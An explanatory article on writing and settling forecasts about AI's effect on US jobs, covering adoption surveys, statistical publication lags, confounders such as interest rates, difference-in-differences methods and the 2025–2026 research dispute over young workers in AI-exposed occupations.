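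With enough thresholds, the answers approximate a full probability distribution, which forecasters can also give directly. Metaculus asks how much employment in various occupations will change from 2025. On December 5, 2026, the combined forecast of 45 people for software developers in 2030 had a median of −6.7%, with a 25% chance of a fall of more than 21.9% and a 25% chance of growth above 5.3%. Asking only whether developer jobs would halve would have missed most of this spread.

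A distribution also makes it easier to compare forecasts with official projections. For 2035, the Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the number of developers would grow by more than 4.9%. The Bureau projects 10% growth for its slightly broader group, so the forecasters thought growth would probably be well below the official figure.

Two people betting against each other can also use a sliding payment instead of a single threshold. Suppose they agree on −7% as the dividing line for developer employment in 2030. The skeptic pays $50 for each percentage point below it and receives $50 for each point above it, up to $1,000 either way. With a single threshold of −20%, the difference between −19.9% and −20.1% would decide the whole bet, but with the sliding payment it changes the amount owed by $10.

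## Setting the date: the delay from a capable model to a published figure

A forecaster can be right about what AI will do to an occupation and still lose a bet because the deadline was too early. Once a model can do a task, firms have to adopt it, reorganize work around it and hire fewer people, and headcount has to fall far enough to notice. Then a statistical agency has to collect, publish and revise the figure. Some of these steps take weeks and others take years.

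### How many businesses use AI

A model that can do a task is not always worth using. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) assumes that a firm switches to AI only when computing, checking and correction together cost less than a worker. Suppose a clerk earning $30 an hour takes an hour to write a claims letter. If AI drafts it for $2 and the clerk checks the draft in 20 minutes, the letter costs $12 instead of $30. If checking takes 57 minutes, it costs $30.50, slightly more than without AI. The effect on jobs therefore depends on when checking becomes quick, which can be long after a model first writes a good letter.

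Estimates of adoption differ widely. The table draws on Esposito and Zhang; Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026); the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026); and *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues.

| Who uses AI | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, to produce goods or services (Census Bureau) | 10% | October 2025 |
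| US businesses, for any function (Census Bureau) | 24% | October 2026 |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees, for any function (Census Bureau) | 41% | October 2026 |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | April–June 2026 |
| Businesses that pay for an AI product (payment data) | Over 50% | September 2026 |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (executives' answers) | 69% | Published February 2026 |

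One reason for the spread is that the Census Bureau's rate counts every business equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, found that 18% of businesses used AI around the end of 2025, but those businesses employed 32% of workers. The second figure is better for questions about jobs. The payment data come from Ramp, a business card company whose customers may buy new software sooner than other firms do.

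A survey's wording also affects the published figure. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. The reported rate jumped from 10% to 17%, more than it had risen in the previous two years. On October 19, 2026, the Bureau changed the question again, because of an executive order, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison hopes the new name won't confuse businesses, but nobody knows yet whether it will. A question about adoption in 2028 needs a rule for handling such changes.

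Adoption rose by about 7 points in the eleven months after the 2025 change. At that pace, half of US businesses would use AI by early 2030. Businesses' plans predict near-term use fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that about the same share were using it in June. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% had such plans between December 2025 and May 2026. By October, 24% were using it.

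### From using AI to needing fewer people

Few businesses report that AI has changed their staffing. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that when the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26, 2.0% said AI had reduced their employment over the past six months and 2.3% said it had increased it. Two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI, the figures were 2.6% and 2.8%. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three.

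Much of the use is still shallow. The same executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which studies businesses that use ChatGPT, describes firms as still learning where to use AI.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the effect of this learning on the statistics the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees write 1,000 reports a month. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI, and output drops to 900. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because official statistics mostly leave out the value of a better way of working. Once the new system is running, the 100 employees write 1,300 reports a month. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J. The firm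 needs all its staff during the dip, so job cuts are more likely to come later.

Electricity is the usual precedent. Esposito and Zhang count from 1896, when a transmission line from Niagara Falls opened, and report that electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power eight years later. The share passed half around 1920. The economic historian Paul David described how many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

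The J-curve is problematic as a forecast because a believer can explain any absence of job losses as the dip. Esposito and Zhang found that US industries more exposed to language models had not lost noticeably more jobs by early 2026, which fits both slow diffusion and no effect at all. Anyone who relies on the J-curve should have to name the year by which the climb will be visible.

Slow adoption could also keep the effect too small to measure. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a 50% improvement in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% if it arrives all at once. If the improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23% and then recover as firms sell more and new products appear. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. But 0.23% of 160 million payroll jobs is about 370,000, less than half the correction the Bureau of Labor Statistics made to its payroll estimate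 in February 2026.

### Why hiring falls before employment

If 10% of an occupation's workers leave it each year and employers replace none of them, employment after t years is 0.9^t times its original level. It halves when:

t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 = 6.6 years

Suppose employers stop hiring but lay nobody off, and 10% of the remaining workers leave each year. Employment is then 10% lower after one year and 27% lower after three. Hiring data would therefore show the change years before a question about whether employment will fall by 25% could resolve Yes.

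The time to halve depends heavily on how many people leave:

| Workers who leave each year | Share whom employers replace | Years until employment halves |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 2.4 |
| 10% | None | 6.6 |
| 7% | None | 9.6 |
| 10% | Half | 13.5 |

The right rate here is the rate at which people leave the occupation. When a paralegal moves to another law firm, JOLTS counts the departure, but the number of paralegals stays the same. The rate can fall once hiring stops, because people who can't find another job stay in the one they have.

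When hiring stops, employment falls faster in a young age group than in an occupation. Everyone aged 22 to 25 will age out of that group within four years, so if employers stopped hiring beginners, its employment would fall by roughly a quarter of its original level each year even if nobody quit. Weak hiring can have causes other than AI, though. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland have found that young graduates' advantage in finding jobs has been declining since about 2000.

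OEWS would add to the delay. Suppose employers stopped hiring in an occupation in May 2026 and 10% of its remaining workers left each year. Employment in the occupation would halve by the end of 2032. Because OEWS pools three years of data, its estimates would not fall below half the original level until the one for May 2034, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish around spring 2035.

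### How fast two occupations shrank

Telephone companies were slow to adopt automatic switching, but operators' jobs disappeared quickly once they did. The first automatic telephone exchange opened in 1892. AT&T, which ran most of the US network, began replacing its operators with mechanical switching only in 1919 and had converted more than half the network by 1940. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that switched at different times and found that the change eliminated most of the operator jobs held by young women. Later groups of young women found other work, but many of the operators who were replaced ended up in worse-paid jobs or none.

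Cities converted one by one, so the decline was slower nationally than in any single city. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted 18,650 operators in May 2010, and it counted 9,750 in May 2015 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2016).

Photographic process workers, who develop and print pictures, are a more recent case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* lists 53,350 operators of photographic processing machines, and the Bureau counted another 31,610 process workers separately. Later editions combine the two groups, including the editions that provide the 2020 figure and the latest figure below, which comes from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*.

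| May | Workers | Average yearly change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 84,960 | |
| 2010 | 57,540 | −6% |
| 2015 | 23,940 | −16% |
| 2020 | 8,880 | −18% |
| 2023 | 5,770 | −13% |

The number fell by 58% from 2010 to 2015, slightly more than the halving that a Metaculus forecaster cited. But the decline had begun years earlier, at a slower pace. In an outlook archived in 2004, *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics already expected little or no growth because of digital cameras. The edition archived in 2008 predicted a rapid decline. If someone had asked in 2004 whether these jobs would halve, the answer would have been No after five years and Yes after ten.

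### Whether employers wait for a recession

The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that about nine-tenths of the US decline in routine jobs since the mid-1980s happened in or close to recessions. Routine jobs, such as assembly or filing, follow set procedures. A plausible explanation is that firms put off reorganizing while business is good, cut staff when sales fall, and then automate the work instead of rehiring.

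Other economists doubt that technology explains the timing. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan pointed out that many routine jobs are in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in most recessions anyway. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied recoveries in 17 countries and found that industries with more routine work had not recently been slower to regain jobs. Photographic process workers don't fit the pattern well either. Their number fell faster after 2010 than between 2004 and 2010, which included a severe recession, though the pooling in OEWS may have shifted some of the recession's losses into later estimates.

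If Jaimovich and Siu are right, a conditional question that counts only when the economy is growing could exclude the period when employers act on AI. A short deadline could also exclude that period, because several years can pass without a recession.

### Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

AI has some advantages over electricity. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs, and a supplier can improve the product without anyone rebuilding a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another argument, that even partial automation of mental work could speed up the adoption of more AI.

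Data on workers partly support this. Esposito and Zhang count from 2019, when the early language model GPT-2 came out, and find that 45% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs seven years later. Only 25% used a computer at work seven years after the first mass-market PCs, and that share didn't reach 46% until 1993. The internet spread about as quickly as AI, from 26% of workers in 2000 to 42% in 2001. But AI's spread looks much faster if counted from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

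But those figures count anyone who uses AI at work, however little. The Metaculus forecasting hub puts daily use at only 15% of workers in May 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists organizational frictions, the work of connecting AI to existing systems, and cost as factors that could slow adoption. Regulation and legal liability could slow it further. A hospital can buy a chatbot in a day and still need years to let it make decisions about patients. New companies built around AI might avoid some of these obstacles, but one Metaculus forecaster expects them to take several years to displace established firms.

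So far, there is much better evidence that people are getting access to AI quickly than that firms are reorganizing quickly, and employment depends mostly on the reorganizing. Many economists seem to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet expected output and labor force participation to stay close to their trends. Some cited the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity.

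### When the figures for December 2028 will be known

The table assumes the Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps its usual schedule. Seasonally adjusted figures, which remove regular patterns such as holiday hiring, take longest to become final because the Bureau re-estimates the adjustment for about five years.

| Indicator | First published | Final before seasonal adjustment | Final after seasonal adjustment |
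|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment and participation (CPS) | Early January 2029 | Early January 2029 | January 2033 |
| Payroll jobs | Early January 2029 | February 2030 | February 2033 |
| Hires and layoffs (JOLTS) | February 2029 | About March 2030 | About March 2033 |
| Unemployment-insurance count | June 2029 | September 2029 | Not adjusted |
| Occupations (OEWS), May 2028 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2029 | Not adjusted |
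| Occupations (OEWS), May 2029 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2030 | Not adjusted |

OEWS has no figure for December. The Bureau took ten months to release its May 2015 estimates and twelve to release its May 2010 estimates. Because of the pooling, a sharp cut in December 2028 would not show in full until the May 2032 estimate, which the Bureau would publish in 2033.

### Choosing the dates

A question should specify the reference period and the publication date separately. "By the end of 2028" could mean the unemployment rate for December, which comes out in January 2029, or the latest rate available on December 31, which is November's. The difference is much larger with OEWS, because the latest estimate available on December 31, 2028 would be for May 2027. The question should also stay open until the figure comes out.

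Asking about several years also helps. Suppose a model that can do a claims clerk's work goes on sale in January 2027. Insurers adopt it at a steady pace over four years. Each insurer takes a year to reorganize and then stops replacing the 10% of its clerks who leave each year.

| End of | Hiring of clerks | Employment of clerks |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | −25% | −1% |
| 2030 | −75% | −11% |
| 2035 | −100% | −46% |

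A question about employment in 2028 would almost certainly resolve No, even though this technology goes on to eliminate nearly half the jobs by 2035. A question about hiring in 2028 would be more informative, if a suitable source exists.

The median Metaculus forecasts put total US employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expected much of the change to come late. They predicted that if AI progress is rapid, labor force participation will fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, with about half of the decline due to AI. Someone who shares these views could expect most questions about job losses that close in 2027 to resolve No and still expect large losses later, so a bet between that person and a skeptic needs at least one date in the 2030s.

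## Separating AI from other causes

A deadline in the 2030s gives both AI and other causes more time to affect employment. A confounder is another cause that moves the indicator at the same time as AI, so people can mistake its effect for AI's. The US labor market has had many confounders since 2022. AI investment also creates jobs, which makes job losses from AI even harder to isolate.

| Cause | Timing | Jobs it affects most | Effect on employment |
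|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022 | Construction, real estate, technology, finance | Lower |
| End of pandemic over-hiring | Mostly 2022–2023 | Software, recruiting, online retail | Lower |
| Tax rule on software development | 2022 to mid-2025 | Software developers, researchers | Lower |
| Offshoring and remote work | Faster since 2020 | Customer service, programming, bookkeeping | Lower in the US |
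| Immigration | High in 2022–2024, much lower since 2025 | Construction, farming, cleaning | Higher, then lower |
| Aging population | Throughout | Most occupations, especially care work | Fewer workers, but more care jobs |
| Tariffs | From early 2025 | Manufacturing, transportation | Mostly lower |
| Government cuts | From early 2025 | Federal employees and contractors | Lower |
| AI investment | Growing since 2023 | Construction, electrical work, equipment manufacturing | Higher |

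Higher interest rates, the end of over-hiring and the tax rule are especially hard to separate from AI, because they affected many of the same office jobs at nearly the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising rates eight months before ChatGPT came out.

The tax rule is less well known. Before 2022, US companies could deduct the cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent $1 million on US developers made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year. It owed tax on the other $900,000, about $189,000 at the 21% rate. Congress restored the immediate deduction for US work in July 2025.

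Remote work may hurt beginners in particular. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that working remotely can slow learning on the job, which makes young workers less attractive to employers.

Other causes can hide an effect of AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers among the ways occupations differ. Tariffs and lower immigration mostly reduce employment in factories, on farms and on building sites, where chatbots do little of the work. If AI reduced office employment by the same percentage, comparing office jobs with these other jobs would show no difference.

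Jobs created by AI investment can make the losses from AI look smaller or larger than they are. Suppose AI eliminates 200,000 office jobs while the construction of data centers adds 150,000 jobs for builders and electricians. Total employment falls by only 50,000, so a question about the total would miss most of the office losses. A question that compares office work with construction would exaggerate them, because the difference between the two changes by 350,000 jobs.

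### Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations

Researchers usually try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations with high and low exposure scores before and after a date, often the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A simple version is:

ln Eₒₜ = αₒ + δₜ + β × Exposedₒ × Afterₜ + εₒₜ

- Eₒₜ is employment in occupation o in month t. The natural logarithm, ln, turns equal percentage changes into equal differences.
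- αₒ is a constant for each occupation, which removes permanent differences in size.
- δₜ is a constant for each month, which removes anything that changes employment in all occupations by the same percentage.
- Exposedₒ is 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for the others. Many studies use the exposure score itself.
- Afterₜ is 1 after the chosen date and 0 before it.
- β is the result, the extra change in exposed occupations.
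- εₒₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Here is an invented example with two groups of occupations.

| | November 2022 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | −5% |
| Unexposed | 2,000,000 | 2,100,000 | +5% |

β is ln 0.95 − ln 1.05, or −0.100, which converts to −9.5%. If exposed occupations had grown as fast as unexposed ones, they would have 1,050,000 workers, so they are 100,000 short.

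AI caused that shortfall only if four assumptions hold:

- Parallel trends: without AI, employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage.
- No anticipation: employers did not change their staffing before the date because they expected AI.
- No spillovers: AI did not affect employment in the unexposed occupations.
- A valid score: the exposure score separates the jobs that AI affects from those it doesn't.

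Nobody can check parallel trends directly, because the assumption concerns what would have happened to the exposed group without exposure (*Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies*, 2025). Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but the pandemic makes those years a poor guide. It also makes the starting date hard to choose, as Fairlie and Wu point out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to follow young workers in exposed occupations. The relative decline in these workers' employment is about 30 percentage points measured from mid-2020, but about 18 measured from November 2022.

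The choice of score also affects the estimate. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) ran the same comparison with scores based on different AI platforms and changed nothing else. The estimates differed because the platforms have different users.

### When higher interest rates look like AI

Suppose both groups in the example would have grown by 8% without AI or higher interest rates. Higher rates take 3 points off growth in unexposed occupations and 9 points off growth in exposed ones. AI takes another 4 points off the exposed group. The published figures are still +5% and −5%, but AI eliminated 40,000 jobs, not 100,000.

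The monthly constant δₜ doesn't solve this, because it removes only the 3 points that both groups share. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) describes the same problem in comparisons between countries. A constant for each country and year absorbs a recession's common effect, but not its extra effect on office work.

Economists disagree about whether jobs exposed to AI are more sensitive to interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that exposed jobs are more sensitive. They found that 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional and technical services, which they consider especially rate-sensitive, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that exposed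 occupations are less rate-sensitive on average, since construction is very sensitive and barely exposed. If they are right, higher rates would partly hide AI's effect. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may fit the 2022 rate increases poorly. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment to interest-rate policy.

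Controlling for another cause can also remove part of AI's effect. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so a control for education would remove the effect of pandemic disruption to schooling. But if AI is best at work that people learn in college, the control also removes some of the effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat their two estimates, about −9% with the control and about −18% without it, as a range.

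Comparing young workers with older ones in similar jobs removes shocks that hit both ages equally, but not the effect of a hiring freeze, which hurts beginners more. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied this comparison to three periods. The relative decline for young workers in exposed industries was about 16% recently, 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–2009 recession. Generative AI can't explain the two earlier declines, but it could have contributed to the latest one. In the latest period, unlike the earlier two, employment in exposed industries did not clearly fall among older workers.

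### When displaced workers find other jobs

The comparison also assumes that AI does not affect unexposed occupations. Suppose that without AI, exposed occupations would have stayed at 1 million jobs and unexposed occupations at 2 million, and that AI eliminates 100,000 of the exposed jobs. Some of the people who lose those jobs move into unexposed jobs that would not otherwise have existed.

| Workers who move | Exposed | Unexposed | Gap | Net loss of jobs |
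|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10% | 0% | −10 points | 100,000 |
| 60,000 | −10% | +3% | −13 points | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | −10% | +5% | −15 points | 0 |

The gap is widest when all the displaced workers have found other jobs. A question that resolves Yes if the gap reaches 12 points would therefore resolve Yes in the best case for workers and No in the worst. If the displaced workers instead filled existing vacancies, other applicants would not get those jobs, and the figures would match those in the first row.

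### Why a gap is not a number of lost jobs

In the first example, exposed occupations were 9.5% behind, yet total employment rose by 50,000. β measures only a difference between groups, so it can have the same value whether total employment grows or shrinks.

β also excludes any effect AI has on both groups equally. If laid-off office workers spend less in shops and restaurants, AI reduces employment there as well. In the example, a 3% loss in both groups would be 90,000 jobs, but δₜ would absorb it and β would not change.

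A large gap can also involve few people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Those workers make up less than 6% of the sample, so the shortfall is only about 1% of all jobs in the sample. The Dallas Fed likewise sees only a slight effect on total unemployment so far.

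Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, estimated how much different groups of workers contributed to the decline since mid-2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment. The rate fell most among AI-exposed workers with strong ties to the labor force, but they are a small share of the unemployed and account for at most a third of the total decline. Less exposed workers account for about half.

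A study that finds no gap may also be too imprecise to exclude large losses. According to Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), US workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. If employers had turned all that time into job cuts, the US would have roughly 2 to 3.5 million fewer jobs. Meng and Chen re-estimated two comparisons that had found no clear decline, and under their assumptions, neither could exclude job cuts that large.

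### Comparisons within the same firm and month

Researchers with payroll records can replace the monthly constant with a separate one for each firm in each month, so that they compare exposed and unexposed jobs within the same company. This removes the effect of anything that changes all of a company's jobs by the same percentage, such as lost customers, expensive loans or general over-hiring.

Suppose a software company's sales fall and it cuts both its programmers and its maintenance technicians by 10%. Comparing the two groups shows no gap. If it instead cuts programmers by 20% and technicians by 10%, programmer employment falls about 11% relative to technician employment (0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89).

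That 11% could still have causes other than AI. The tax rule made programmers more expensive but not technicians, and a company can move programming abroad while keeping its maintenance staff. Higher interest rates may lead it to cancel new software projects but not repairs. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) controls for industry-wide shocks and finds that they do not explain the slowdown in coders' employment growth. This points to a cause specific to the occupation, but here too that cause could be AI, taxes or offshoring.

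The firm-month constants can also remove part of AI's effect. If one company uses AI to win customers from a rival and the rival cuts all its staff, the rival's constant absorbs those losses.

In the ADP data, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, is about 19% without firm-month constants and about 7% with them. The two estimates come from different samples, so causes that affect whole firms may not explain all of the difference.

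### Ways to settle a causal question

Two people who want to bet on whether AI caused job losses can agree on the analysis in advance. They might ask, "Using CPS data through December 2029 and the code we saved today, will β for workers aged 22 to 25 be −0.10 or lower?" Neither can choose a more favorable method after seeing the result, and anyone can run the code on public data.

Question writers have to specify more than the equation. In August 2025 the Stanford researchers estimated a within-firm decline of 11.7 log points for the young workers most exposed to AI (log points are close to percentages when changes are small). Their August 2026 version gives 5.3 with the same equation and sample rules, but it adds newer data, matches job titles to occupations more accurately and fills in missing occupations. A question about whether the decline was more than 10 log points would have switched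 from Yes to No.

The choice of data can even reverse a result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a rival team's equation for separating AI from remote work to their own payroll records, and found that AI exposure predicted the fall in junior hiring. Remote work predicted it in the rival team's data, which came from online profiles. Weighting can also change an estimate. The first of Meng and Chen's papers reports a CPS estimate that shrinks from −0.127 to −0.020 when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally. The bettors would also have to accept the risk that the parallel trends assumption fails, in which case even a perfectly specified analysis gives the wrong answer about AI.

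Naming a future study to settle the question takes less work, because somebody else does the analysis. For example, a question could use a specific series from the Stanford team's public AI Economic Indicators, which are updated every month. However, researchers can change their methods or stop publishing. The Stanford paper's headline figure went from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the first two were estimates adjusted for firm-wide shocks and the third is a simpler comparison. On the simpler measure, the first figure would have been 15%. The team also calls its results descriptive, not causal, so a question based on them would not establish that AI was responsible.

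A panel of judges can weigh all the evidence, including data and methods that nobody foresaw when the question was written. But judges can read the same question differently. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Bharat Chandar, one of the Stanford authors, describes a *Wall Street Journal* panel that asked economists about AI's effect on the number of jobs. Five predicted a net loss, eight no change and two a net gain. Chandar predicted a loss, but he was thinking of labor force participation over about 50 years, all else equal. He suspects that colleagues who answered "no change" meant a very small or very uncertain change.

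A panel of judges needs a defined indicator, a date and a counterfactual. Asking each judge for a number and using the median works better than asking for a verdict. For example, each judge could estimate how much higher US employment would have been in 2030 without generative AI. Each side can name one judge, and those two can choose a third.

The last option is an adversarial collaboration, an idea promoted by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand which results would change their minds. This makes the losing side more likely to accept the answer, but it is slow and needs willing opponents. The dispute over interest rates has already included a small step in this direction, when Iscenko and Curto Millet suggested a check and the Stanford researchers ran it. The check didn't settle the dispute, partly because the two sides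 hadn't first agreed on how to measure sensitivity to interest rates.

A full collaboration could look for a case where the two explanations make different predictions. If high interest rates caused the decline, the gap should narrow after rates fall, but if AI caused it, the gap should keep widening as more firms use AI. The two sides would have to agree on how far rates must fall and how long to wait. A new rise in rates could still spoil the test.

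For a private bet, a fixed analysis of public data is usually best, with one neutral person to decide what happens if the data become unusable. A panel is better for a large public question, where the stakes justify the cost.

### When an outcome question is enough

Most decisions don't require knowing the cause. A state that has to fund unemployment benefits, for example, needs to know how many people will claim them. Forecasts of outcomes also include the effects of recessions, wars and new laws. Chandar deliberately left these out of his answer, and he writes that he would hesitate to bet much money on it because of that.

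One objection is that the cause affects what happens next, since jobs lost to high interest rates may return when rates fall, while jobs lost to AI may not. But a forecaster can ask about that directly, for instance by asking whether employment of young programmers will be back at its 2022 level by 2032. Someone who blames interest rates should give a recovery a higher probability than someone who blames AI.

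Knowing the cause matters more when a policy targets it. Borovičková and Macaluso note that retraining programs for occupations exposed to AI would not help the less exposed workers who account for much of the decline in job finding. A government considering such a program, or a tax on AI to pay for it, needs an estimate, even an uncertain one, of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

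## The dispute over young workers, 2025–2026

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Economists have since looked for the same effect in payroll records, household surveys and government registers in four countries. Their results range from no effect to a gap of 19%. Few of these results contradict each other outright, because the teams had not agreed on a question beforehand and each chose its own outcome, age group, comparison and starting date.

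### What each team measured

The latest Stanford figures come from a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure score. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81, the exposed group is 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the rest. The cause was weaker hiring, since the share of young workers leaving their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

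Two other American studies had similar findings. The Dallas Fed found in household data that young workers' employment share in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% to 15.5%. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors instead of occupations. For the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

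The best-known finding of no effect comes from the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), which tracks the occupational mix of the whole workforce. The mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the change had begun before AI was in wide use, and exposure to AI had no visible relationship with employment or unemployment. The analysis covered the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October 14, 2026, update again found no clear link.

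Research on unemployment is split. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise among recent graduates in summer 2026, whether they compared them with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. But in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially for the young. People in those occupations were not losing jobs faster but were taking longer to find new ones, which fits the slower job finding that Borovičková and Macaluso reported.

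Outside the US, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot use had no detectable effect on either, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

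| Study | Data and period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2025 | ADP payrolls, to July 2025 | Ages 22–25, most against least exposed, adjusted for firm-wide changes | Employment down 13% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2026 | ADP payrolls, November 2022 to June 2026 | Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths against the other three | Employment gap of 19% |
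| Dallas Fed | Household survey, since 2022 | Young workers in exposed occupations | Employment share down from 16.4% to 15.5% |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New college graduates | Majors by exposure | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |
| Yale Budget Lab | Household survey, from November 2022, updated October 2026 | Occupational mix of all workers, against earlier periods | Slightly faster change that predates AI |
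| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey, summer 2026 | Graduates aged 22–25, against earlier summers and other groups | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Kaymak | Movements in and out of unemployment, since late 2022 | More against less exposed occupations | Unemployment up more, through slower job finding |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish survey and registers, to 2024 | Chatbot users against non-users | No effect on pay or hours above 1% |
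| Banque de France | French hiring, since late 2022 | More against less exposed occupations | Young people's permanent hiring down more, headcount not |
| Statistics Canada | Canadian hiring, published 2026 | More against less exposed jobs | Youth hiring also down where exposure is low |

### A large gap and a small total

The disagreement between Stanford and Yale is mostly about which workers to count. The first finding in Stanford's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is that there were no economy-wide job losses. Martha Gimbel, who leads the Yale work, accepts that there may be "very specific impacts in very targeted populations" (quoted in Fortune, *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*, 2025).

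The Yale index would barely change even if the Stanford result held for the whole country. The missing young workers amount to about 1% of all jobs in the ADP sample. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, half in exposed occupations, and one exposed job disappears. The exposed share falls from 50% to 49.5% (49 of 99), so the index rises by half a point. If an older worker takes the job instead, the index doesn't change, because it doesn't account for age. Yale's researchers looked separately at graduates, and Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports a slightly wider difference in job mix between those aged 20 to 24 and those aged 25 to 34.

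The 19% gap also nearly disappears when all young workers are counted together, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses.

| Workers aged 22–25 in the ADP sample | Share of jobs, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| Other three fifths | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

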